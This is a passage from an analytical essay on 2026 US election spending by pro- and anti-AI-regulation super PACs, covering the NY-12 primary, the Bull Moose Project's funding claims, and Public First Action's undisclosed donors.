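Most of the spending came in the last few weeks before the vote. *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, which a supporter posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, put the network's spending on attacks at about $2.5 million. The total was still about that in late May but had more than tripled by the vote.

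| Date of count | Spent against Bores | Spent for Bores by AI-linked groups | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | About $0.45 million | Not given | City & State |
| April 2026 | About $2.5 million | Not given | *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* |
| 17 June 2026 | $7.6 million | More than $10 million | Brown and colleagues |
| 23 June 2026 | $8.15 million | $19.4 million | Nguyen |

Published totals for the attacks agree closely because one super PAC paid for them. Totals for the other side vary with the date and the groups each reporter included. The $19.4 million total covers Public First's Democratic super PAC, Larsen's You Can Push Back, and Dream NYC, which began with a large gift from an Anthropic employee. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) gives about $15 million for Public First alone.

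Larger totals combine spending for and against Bores. Sledge reports $21.3 million from the two main networks, excluding Larsen and Dream NYC. The $27 million in several headlines includes them. Sataua's total of more than $40 million covers all outside money in the race, whether or not it was related to AI. That spending made this the most expensive House primary of the cycle. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million in support of Lasher.

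By any of these counts, groups that favoured AI regulation spent considerably more supporting Bores than Leading the Future spent opposing him. This was surprising, because the press had introduced him as the victim of overwhelming tech spending. It also made Vlasto's "bought and sold" charge more plausible in June than it would have been in November.

### What the result can show

Bores lost narrowly to Micah Lasher. With 94 per cent of ballot scanners reporting, unofficial results gave Lasher 39.0 per cent, Bores 35.0 and Schlossberg 10.8, according to PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026). An Emerson College poll in May had put Bores two points behind Lasher.

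His allies think that the attacks nearly won him the seat. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before the network intervened, and that the backlash took him "within a few thousand votes" of Congress. The supporter's April update put Bores's chances at 30 per cent, up from 20 per cent in October, partly because the attacks had brought him favourable national coverage. Bores's campaign told Nguyen that its own polling found that voters who had received negative information about him were more inclined to support him.

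These people all wanted Bores to win or had quarrelled with the network, and a campaign has good reason to publicise polls like that. But Lis Smith, a Democratic strategist, also thought the advertisements helped a candidate who "wasn't exactly a well-known quantity". The theory that they backfired at least explains how a little-known assemblyman finished far ahead of a Kennedy.

The attacks may still have lost him votes. Bores lost by four points, and $8 million of hostile advertising could easily have moved 2% of voters from him to Lasher, enough to decide the race. The attacks may have made Bores famous in the winter and then hurt him in June, when most of the money was spent. His supporters' $19 million arrived at about the same time, so the final vote doesn't show how much effect each side's spending had.

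The effect of the charge about effective altruists is even harder to isolate. The best-known advertisement was about ICE, and the one about money blamed corporations. Lasher also had Nadler's support and was the favourite. The *New Yorker* informally canvassed the district and found residents just as concerned about the cost of living, Israel and Donald Trump. Since Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a voter who cared about AI safety could support either man. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, said before the vote, "We win either way," and described Lasher as "very good on AI issues too."

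Measuring the charge's effect would require showing some voters the claim about effective altruist money and others the advertisement about Palantir, then comparing how their opinions of Bores changed. Nobody has published such a test. The vote is consistent with the charge having hurt Bores a little, helped him a little, or gone unnoticed by almost all voters. The last seems most likely, because so little of the advertising that reporters described mentioned effective altruism.

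The network may have wanted to frighten politicians more than to persuade voters. The April update argued that the network could claim credit for Bores's probable defeat even without having caused it, and reported that the author's friends in Washington thought the strategy was working. Bores wrote that Democratic leaders had already told candidates in competitive seats to avoid talking about AI. If so, the attacks may have had some effect before anyone voted.

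After the primary, however, the network did little to hold up Bores's loss as an example. Asked about it, Vlasto told Axios only that the network would keep backing candidates who favoured a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took the lack of celebration as a sign that the network knew it had not caused the defeat. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes how Lasher used his victory speech to tell the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either. By October he was calling for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. On the day of the New York primary, the Republican Doug Fiefia won his race for the Utah state Senate after defying White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill.

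### The network changes course and loses donors

Before the primary, the network had already accepted the RAISE Act, the law that made Bores its target. It had opposed his original bill but accepted the milder version that Hochul signed, and by June 2026 it had endorsed the act outright. Opposing the first draft was consistent with accepting a milder law. But Vlasto complained about "doomer supporters" in January, after Hochul had signed the milder version, and the network kept attacking Bores for months.

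The endorsement seems to have had more to do with OpenAI than with Bores. Transformer reported that OpenAI employees pressed Chris Lehane about the company's links to the network at a tense meeting in May. They were also unhappy that OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill shielding AI companies from liability. OpenAI dropped its support for that bill, endorsed a stronger one, and suggested that the stronger bill and the RAISE Act could be models for federal law. The network made similar changes in the same period. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI caused the network's changes, but it is hard to see why else a network that regarded the RAISE Act as the work of ideologues would have come round to it.

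A backlash among OpenAI's staff also led Greg Brockman to withdraw his second $25 million, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Ron Conway, another of the network's donors, regretted giving at all, his employee Jay Carney told Politico. The network reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026.

Hashim and Irwin of Transformer say the network was "in dire straits". That seems too strong for a group with more than $20 million in the bank, and Leamer had already accused Transformer of being on the other side. The filings support their more modest point that the network had stopped attracting new money. Its spending had also become hard to reconcile with its stated purpose, since it put $200,000 behind Nathaniel Moran, a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

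### The November elections

The network largely stayed out of close races in the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. In *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) puts Leading the Future's general-election spending at about $10 million, mostly in safe seats.

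The network lost the close race on which it spent the most. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 per cent to 46.7. In Montana, the network spent $590,000 on the Republican Aaron Flint, who conceded the day after the vote. It did better in Florida, where the Democrat Jared Moskowitz kept his House seat with its support.

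Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own record was mixed. It had spent $857,000 on Moskowitz's losing opponent and backed Rhett Marques, a Republican who lost in Alabama. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that Republicans with support from either network mostly lost the closest races. This suggests that party mattered more than a candidate's position on AI safety.

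Still, a candidate could evidently sound like a doomer and win. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, had called for a ban on superintelligent AI, which was much more than Bores had asked for, and described the issue as "the existential crisis of our time". White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that El-Sayed won even though a conservative AI group spent just over $1 million supporting his opponent.

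Months of attacks on doomers had not made Americans comfortable with AI either. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57 per cent of voters thought its risks outweighed its benefits. The *Politico* poll that Forlini cited also found that most Americans worried about catastrophe. Without comparable polls from before the attacks, these results cannot show whether the campaign changed anyone's mind, and fear might have been higher without it. Voters who feared AI also did not necessarily base their votes on it. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th out of 39.

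Much of the hostility was about local data centres. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life, and in November voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Calling the safety movement a front for effective altruist billionaires gives these opponents no reason to accept a data centre in their area.

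## How far is the charge true, and how did safety advocates answer?

The charge against effective altruist funders combines four claims: a few donors pay for much of the work on AI safety, they direct what the people doing that work say, they hide their money, and Americans' worry about AI is therefore manufactured. Leading the Future's allies tended to treat these as one claim, but each needs its own evidence, because a donor can dominate a field without controlling what people in it say, or control much of it openly.

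### A field with few funders

Moskovitz's own grantmaker agrees that the field has too few donors. In October 2025, shortly before becoming Coefficient Giving, it acknowledged holding "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and publicly appealed for new donors to join it and "correct our blind spots", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* A November 2026 *New York Times* article, excerpted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, calls Moskovitz the biggest funder of nonprofits devoted to AI safety.

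The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, is an example of how the same few funders recur. It lists Open Philanthropy as its largest donor and also gets money from the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* describes all four as closely tied to effective altruism.

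This concentration of funding is a problem even if every grantee is honest. When ten organisations with the same main funder agree that AI is dangerous, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independently funded organisations, because the funder may have picked them for holding that view.

### Do the donors direct what people say?

Tarbell places reporters in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, *The Guardian* and NBC News and pays their salaries. It had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025. The Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' published work and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. In the most awkward case, the fellow at NBC News covered accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence critics. One of those critics was the Future of Life Institute, which helps fund Tarbell. NBC told its readers about the connection.

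Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said that fellows and their newsrooms "maintain complete autonomy", and the Examiner reported no instance of a donor ordering, altering or blocking a story. The Examiner's case depends on which subjects the fellows covered, but these included cheating in schools, deepfakes and the energy use of data centres, which many reporters not paid by Tarbell also cover. The Examiner didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, which would have been better evidence.

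The newspaper also pointed to The Argument, a centre-left outlet that received $1 million from Open Philanthropy and later ran several articles critical of AI companies. The grant was for journalism on abundance, progress and economic growth, so it is weak evidence that anyone paid for the articles on AI.

Transformer is a better test because Coefficient Giving is its primary funder. In its article on Anthropic's wealth, Transformer disclosed this funding and reported an accusation by Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, that Coefficient had refused to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests." Transformer has also published two damaging articles about Public First Action, the main political group on the safety side. If funders tightly controlled Transformer, it probably would not have run these articles, though its editors may still share many of the funders'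 assumptions.

Elmore's complaint suggests that donors influence the field mainly by choosing which groups to fund. If she is right, this influence works against the most radical groups. Transformer expected PauseAI and similar groups to get little of the money from Anthropic's shareholders, and groups whose work makes the company look responsible to do well. Some of those groups are supposed to check Anthropic's safety claims. METR, which evaluates AI models, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, but the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had published no policy on gifts from employees of the leading laboratories.

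Critics within AI safety fear almost the opposite of what Leading the Future alleges. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. In the same outlet, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argues that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. Such criticism would be unlikely if a few donors dictated what the field says.

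Humans First also began at Hendrycks's centre. In March 2026 the group held a meeting in a church hall for several dozen New Yorkers, including an associate of Steve Bannon and a veteran of the left-wing Sunrise Movement. A month later it relaunched as a movement of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that left and right worked too differently for the original plan to succeed.

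Suspicious Trump allies had some grounds for calling this astroturf. A safety organisation started the project, and the Washington Examiner reported early funding from Open Philanthropy, though it is unclear from the article whether that money went to the project or only to the centre. Kremer's account is consistent with the money going only to the centre. She said that Moskovitz had not given to the centre for several years, that Humans First had separated from it before she arrived, and that "We have not taken any money from him." She said she joined because of stories of chatbots manipulating children.

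Kremer's denial addresses her group's current funding but not its origins. There is no public evidence that Moskovitz or the centre decides what Humans First says. But if Moskovitz's money stopped years ago, Hendrycks's attack on utilitarians is also weaker evidence of independence, because Hendrycks had no grant to lose.

### The "$43 billion machine"

The largest figure in the campaign against effective altruism comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the conservative Bull Moose Project that the *New York Post* used in spring 2026. Its summary describes a "pipeline" of money from effective altruist donors and "the people behind Anthropic". The group added the $5.9 billion that these people had already given to the $37.8 billion that they had promised to reach this total.

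Of the $5.9 billion already given, $3.9 billion appears to be grants that the Project attributes to Coefficient Giving. Those grants also paid for malaria vaccine trials and farm animal welfare, and the summary has no separate figure for AI. Weiss-Blatt counted more than $1 billion for work on existential risk. That count covers different donors and dates, but it suggests that AI received only a minority of the $5.9 billion.

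The $37.8 billion is an estimate of what Anthropic's seven co-founders might give away one day. Transformer had published the same figure in March 2026 and explained how it got there. Each founder had pledged 80 per cent of their wealth, *Forbes* estimated that each owned about 1.8 per cent of the company, and investors had just valued Anthropic at $380 billion:

0.80 × 0.018 × $380 billion ≈ $5.4 billion each, or $37.8 billion for seven.

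The unrounded product is closer to $38.3 billion, so the Project probably took its figure from Transformer's calculation or one that rounded in the same way. None of this money is earmarked for AI, and Transformer noted that much of it might go to bed nets and other global health work. The estimate may now be too low. By September, Campaign Legal Center put Anthropic's value at close to $1 trillion, and at that valuation the pledges would be worth more than twice as much if the founders still held similar shares. The Project was right that a very large amount of money is coming, but it had no basis for treating all of it as a fund for AI regulation.

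The Project also counted people who are not effective altruists. Moskovitz is one, and Sam Bankman-Fried was the movement's most notorious donor until FTX collapsed in 2022. But the Project also included Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix who joined Anthropic's board in 2025. Its summary offers no evidence that either man belongs to the movement. This matters most for the Project's figure of $611 million in political giving, of which Moskovitz accounts for only $135 million.

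The Bull Moose Project reports in its summary that 99.8 per cent of the $611 million given by the whole group of donors went to Democrats. Its press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report* (Buzzetti), applies the same percentage only to donations by "Anthropic founder, board, and employee", a different group that does not include Moskovitz. The two percentages could match by coincidence, but it is more likely that somebody applied the figure to the wrong group. The press release also says the groups spent $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes", but that total includes funding for malaria vaccines.

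Moskovitz's own political giving was entirely Democratic by the Project's count, but safety money in the 2026 elections was less one-sided. Koltai found that Public First Action gave $15.4 million to its Democratic super PAC and $7.9 million to its Republican one. The Project says the movement hires Republicans "to provide them cover". If even working with Republicans is proof of a hidden Democratic bias, it is hard to see what would count against the theory.

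The Project's own backing is only partly known. Pixel Envy says the Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute. It also says that Trump's former chief of staff oversees the institute and that Trump gave the institute $1 million. Pixel Envy places the Project on OpenAI's side of the fight over AI policy but cites no payment to it from OpenAI or Leading the Future, and there is no public evidence of one.

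### Public First Action and its unnamed donors

The complaint about hidden money is much stronger against the safety movement's election spending than against its philanthropy. Tarbell publishes its funders, and critics could map the field largely because so many of its grants are public. Public First Action, which spends on elections, is less open about its donors.

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, launched Public First Action in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it was giving the group $20 million, saying that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side. It doubled its support in July. Anthropic said the group may use both gifts only for public education and policy work, not to influence elections.

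On 30 June, Public First Action claimed to have raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). Nobody outside the group can check that total, but if it is right, about $60 million came from donors other than Anthropic, which had by then given only its first $20 million. Carson told CNBC that donors included employees of OpenAI and Google, but he named no one (*What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections*, 2026).

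Some individual donors are publicly known because they gave directly to the super PACs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, which the super PAC can spend on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million in the second quarter.

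Anthropic's gift to Public First Action could not pay for elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* pointed out in the spring that the $5.5 million the group had by then passed to its super PACs must therefore have come from other donors, all of them anonymous. By November the sum had grown to $24.3 million, on Koltai's figures. The restriction also achieves less than it seems to, because Anthropic's $40 million can pay for polling and issue advertisements, which frees other donors' money for campaigns.

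Transformer called this ironic for a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who had openly given $500,000 to one of the super PACs, replied that the arrangement "seems pretty standard." It is legal and common, but less open than Leading the Future's. Leading the Future's super PACs name their donors, and its own secretive nonprofit, Build American AI, is not the main channel for its election money.

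A Colorado primary at the end of June looked even worse. Public First Action gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latinos. The super PAC spent $1 million promoting Manny Rutinel, a state legislator who had sponsored AI bills, and $1 million attacking his opponent. The ads were about immigration, drug prices and voting rights. Voters could not have known where the money came from, because the filing that would disclose it was not due until after the vote. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* revealed the transfer the day after Rutinel won.

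Public First's spokesman confirmed the payment and said that Latino Victory Fund had chosen the advertisements itself. That addresses who controlled the advertisements, but not whether the source of the money was properly disclosed. Transformer described the method, without naming the groups, to Shanna Ports, a lawyer at Campaign Legal Center. She said it resembled other tactics groups use "to conceal where the money came from".

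None of this shows that Moskovitz is behind Public First Action. He is not among the donors named in these reports, but the group's secrecy makes it impossible to rule him out. A spokesman for Moskovitz and Cari Tuna also declined to tell the *Times* which nonprofit received their Anthropic shares, as Jacobine's excerpt shows. They moved the shares, now worth billions, in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally.

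### Is public worry manufactured?

People who believe the panic over AI is manufactured got their best example in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a warning about superintelligence. His posts drew 173 million views. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that the popular story of an ordinary programmer who became frightened was misleading. He argued that Coxon had belonged to an organised ideological movement before he joined either OpenAI or Anthropic, and that its members helped him choose his timing and spread his message.

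Even Goertzel accepted that Coxon's fear seemed sincere. Practised publicists can bring a sincere warning to many more people, and this one may have changed public opinion. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, cites Blue Rose Research polling suggesting that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the previous year. So organised advocates probably can increase worry about AI. But in July more than 1,000 employees of AI laboratories had already endorsed pacing AI development, and soon after Coxon resigned, Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it too. Their warnings gave people a reason to worry that did not depend on trusting a nonprofit.

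Much of the anger has other causes. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised the building of data centres and AI systems "that no one asked for". Matthew Adelstein, the student who had disputed Weiss-Blatt's map, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the billionaires talk about something else.

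This is a good reply to Sacks, but it is slightly inconvenient for safety advocates, who often cite polls in which most Americans want more regulation of AI. Many of those Americans may want it for reasons that have little to do with extinction, such as anger about electricity bills, and they don't necessarily support safety tests for frontier models.

Adelstein also argued that some wealthy people taking a risk seriously "isn't an argument against it." He is right, because the wealth of donors on either side, Andreessen included, doesn't determine whether AI is dangerous. But funding does affect how much weight to give the number of people warning about the danger. Someone who learns that a single philanthropist supports many of them should rely less on their numbers and look harder at their arguments, and Sacks and his allies mostly didn't examine those arguments.

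### Replies that return the charge

Another common answer is that the accusers have rich backers too. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts from dozens of X accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including claims that effective altruism was a "doomer cult" and that AI safety belonged to the "woke left". All nine became far more common just after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz or the White House, though some prominent ones had no known link to the industry. Johnston conceded that safety groups were well funded and deserved scepticism, but concluded that the accusation "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets."

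The timing of the posts does not prove coordination, because he had chosen accounts that were already promoting these attacks, and people who dislike the same news often post about it on the same day. His conclusion exposes a double standard, but it has no bearing on whether the original claims about Moskovitz's money are true.

Moskovitz has answered only part of the charge. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he told the *Times* in November, in a statement that Jacobine quotes. He added that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. Together with the transfer of his shares, this is a real reply to the suggestion that he wants regulation to enrich himself, because an investor protecting his stake would not usually ask the company to slow down in the week it went public. He did not address whether his philanthropy has too much influence over AI policy. Coefficient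 Giving's admission about its "concentrated share" comes closer to answering that than anything its spokesmen have told the press about nonpartisan work.

Carson has mainly returned the accusation. When his group announced its $80 million, Axios reported him saying that the project "to counter anti-regulatory voices in our democracy is winning" and that voters wanted safeguards. That is a claim about popularity, not about who supplied the money. Nathan Calvin of Encode didn't answer the charge either when he spoke to Axios after the New York primary. He discussed whether the attacks on Alex Bores had worked.

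### Answering money with money

The safety side's most practical response was to create a political fund of its own to rival Leading the Future. Eth, in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, argued that even a smaller fund could offset Leading the Future's power to intimidate politicians. With large donors on both sides, a politician has less to fear from either and can follow public opinion, which favours regulation. Eth also expected the first few million dollars spent in a race to have more effect than later millions.

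Public First copied Leading the Future's method, including its evasions. In Texas, Public First's two partisan super PACs backed a Republican and a Democrat with opposite messages about Trump, and Koltai found that neither advertisement mentioned AI.

Guardrails Alliance tried to look less like a billionaire's project. Democratic organisers founded it with support from tech workers and unions (Axios). It launched in June 2026 with $5 million (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*) and put $250,000 behind Bores (Blavity). In October it announced $1.2 million of advertising against two Republicans and a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Its backers do not fit the story about Moskovitz well, but it also has a 501(c)(4) beside its super PAC. Some Democrats complained that by attacking members of their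 party, it could help elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI.

Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections by mid-October. One donor, Jacob Eliosoff, runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community. He told Curi that he started giving after he saw Leading the Future raise money and pick candidates, because he did not want politicians to be afraid of "a very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity". Cohen had given Transformer much the same reason for his $500,000 donation. Leading the Future's own fundraising and electioneering thus helped draw safety donors into politics.
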